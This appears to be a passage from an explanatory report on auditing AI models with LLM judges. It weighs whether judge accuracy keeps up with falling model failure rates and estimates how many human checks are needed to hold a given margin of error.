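The physicists reviewed only questions with no accepted attempt, so they could not have found wrong answers that graders accepted. Also, not every benchmark is close to its ceiling. GPT-5.6-Sol's score on HLE-Physics rose from 47% to 79% after Ansari and colleagues removed the flawed questions, but many real failures remained.

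Borderline cases cause a similar problem outside physics. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), judges classified answers as accurate or not. They were right about 96% to 97% of the time overall, but only about 60% to 70% of the time on ambiguous items. With the basic prompt, those items made up roughly 8% of the verdicts and 88% of the errors. If improving a model removes its clear mistakes first, ambiguous cases will make up a larger share of the mistakes that remain. The judge's overall accuracy could then stay high while its accuracy on the outputs that decide the failure rate fell. People may disagree about ambiguous items too, so some of the judge's apparent errors could be human errors.

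### The optimistic and pessimistic readings

Optimists can point to JudgeBench, where the error rate of Google's models fell from 16% to under 4% in eleven months. If judges keep improving this fast on tasks with clear answers, they could stay ahead of the models they check, especially when they can consult official solutions or run tests.

Human work can also be reused from one model to the next. Experts repaired 29 of the 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed-matter physics, and Ansari and colleagues then used the corrected set to grade six models. Grading another model requires no new expert work as long as the grader can match its answers to the corrected key. Many decisions also need only an absolute margin of error, and the number of checks needed to reach it falls as the model improves, even if the judge does not improve.

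The best argument for pessimism starts from the square rule. Under that rule, the 4.5-fold fall in the judge's error rate that Google achieved on JudgeBench offsets only about a twofold fall in the model's failure rate. Google also measured that improvement on a fixed set of answers, whereas newer models make mistakes that are harder to catch. Often no judge is clearly better than the newest model, and Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes grew more similar as the models became more capable.

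Pessimists can add that human mistakes matter more as failures become rarer, so more of the remaining checks are slow expert reviews, like those in *Hard2Verify*, which took two and a half hours per solution. Total human hours could then rise even when the number of checks falls.

The evidence for the optimistic reading is strongest on tasks with answers that a judge can verify, and the evidence for the pessimistic reading is strongest on preferences, long agent sessions and rare severe failures. Under both readings, though, a relative margin requires more checks as the model improves. With Neyman allocation, it requires 104 checks at a 20% failure rate. At a 1% failure rate, it requires 1,255 if the judge has improved in step with the model and 2,574 if the judge hasn't improved at all. Whether the developer needs a relative or an absolute margin therefore matters more than which reading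 is right.

Developers can test these interpretations on their own systems by recording the model's failure rate and the judge's error rate on its outputs at every audit. If the judge's error rate falls more slowly than the square of the failure rate, the next audit will need more random checks than the last to keep the same relative margin of error.
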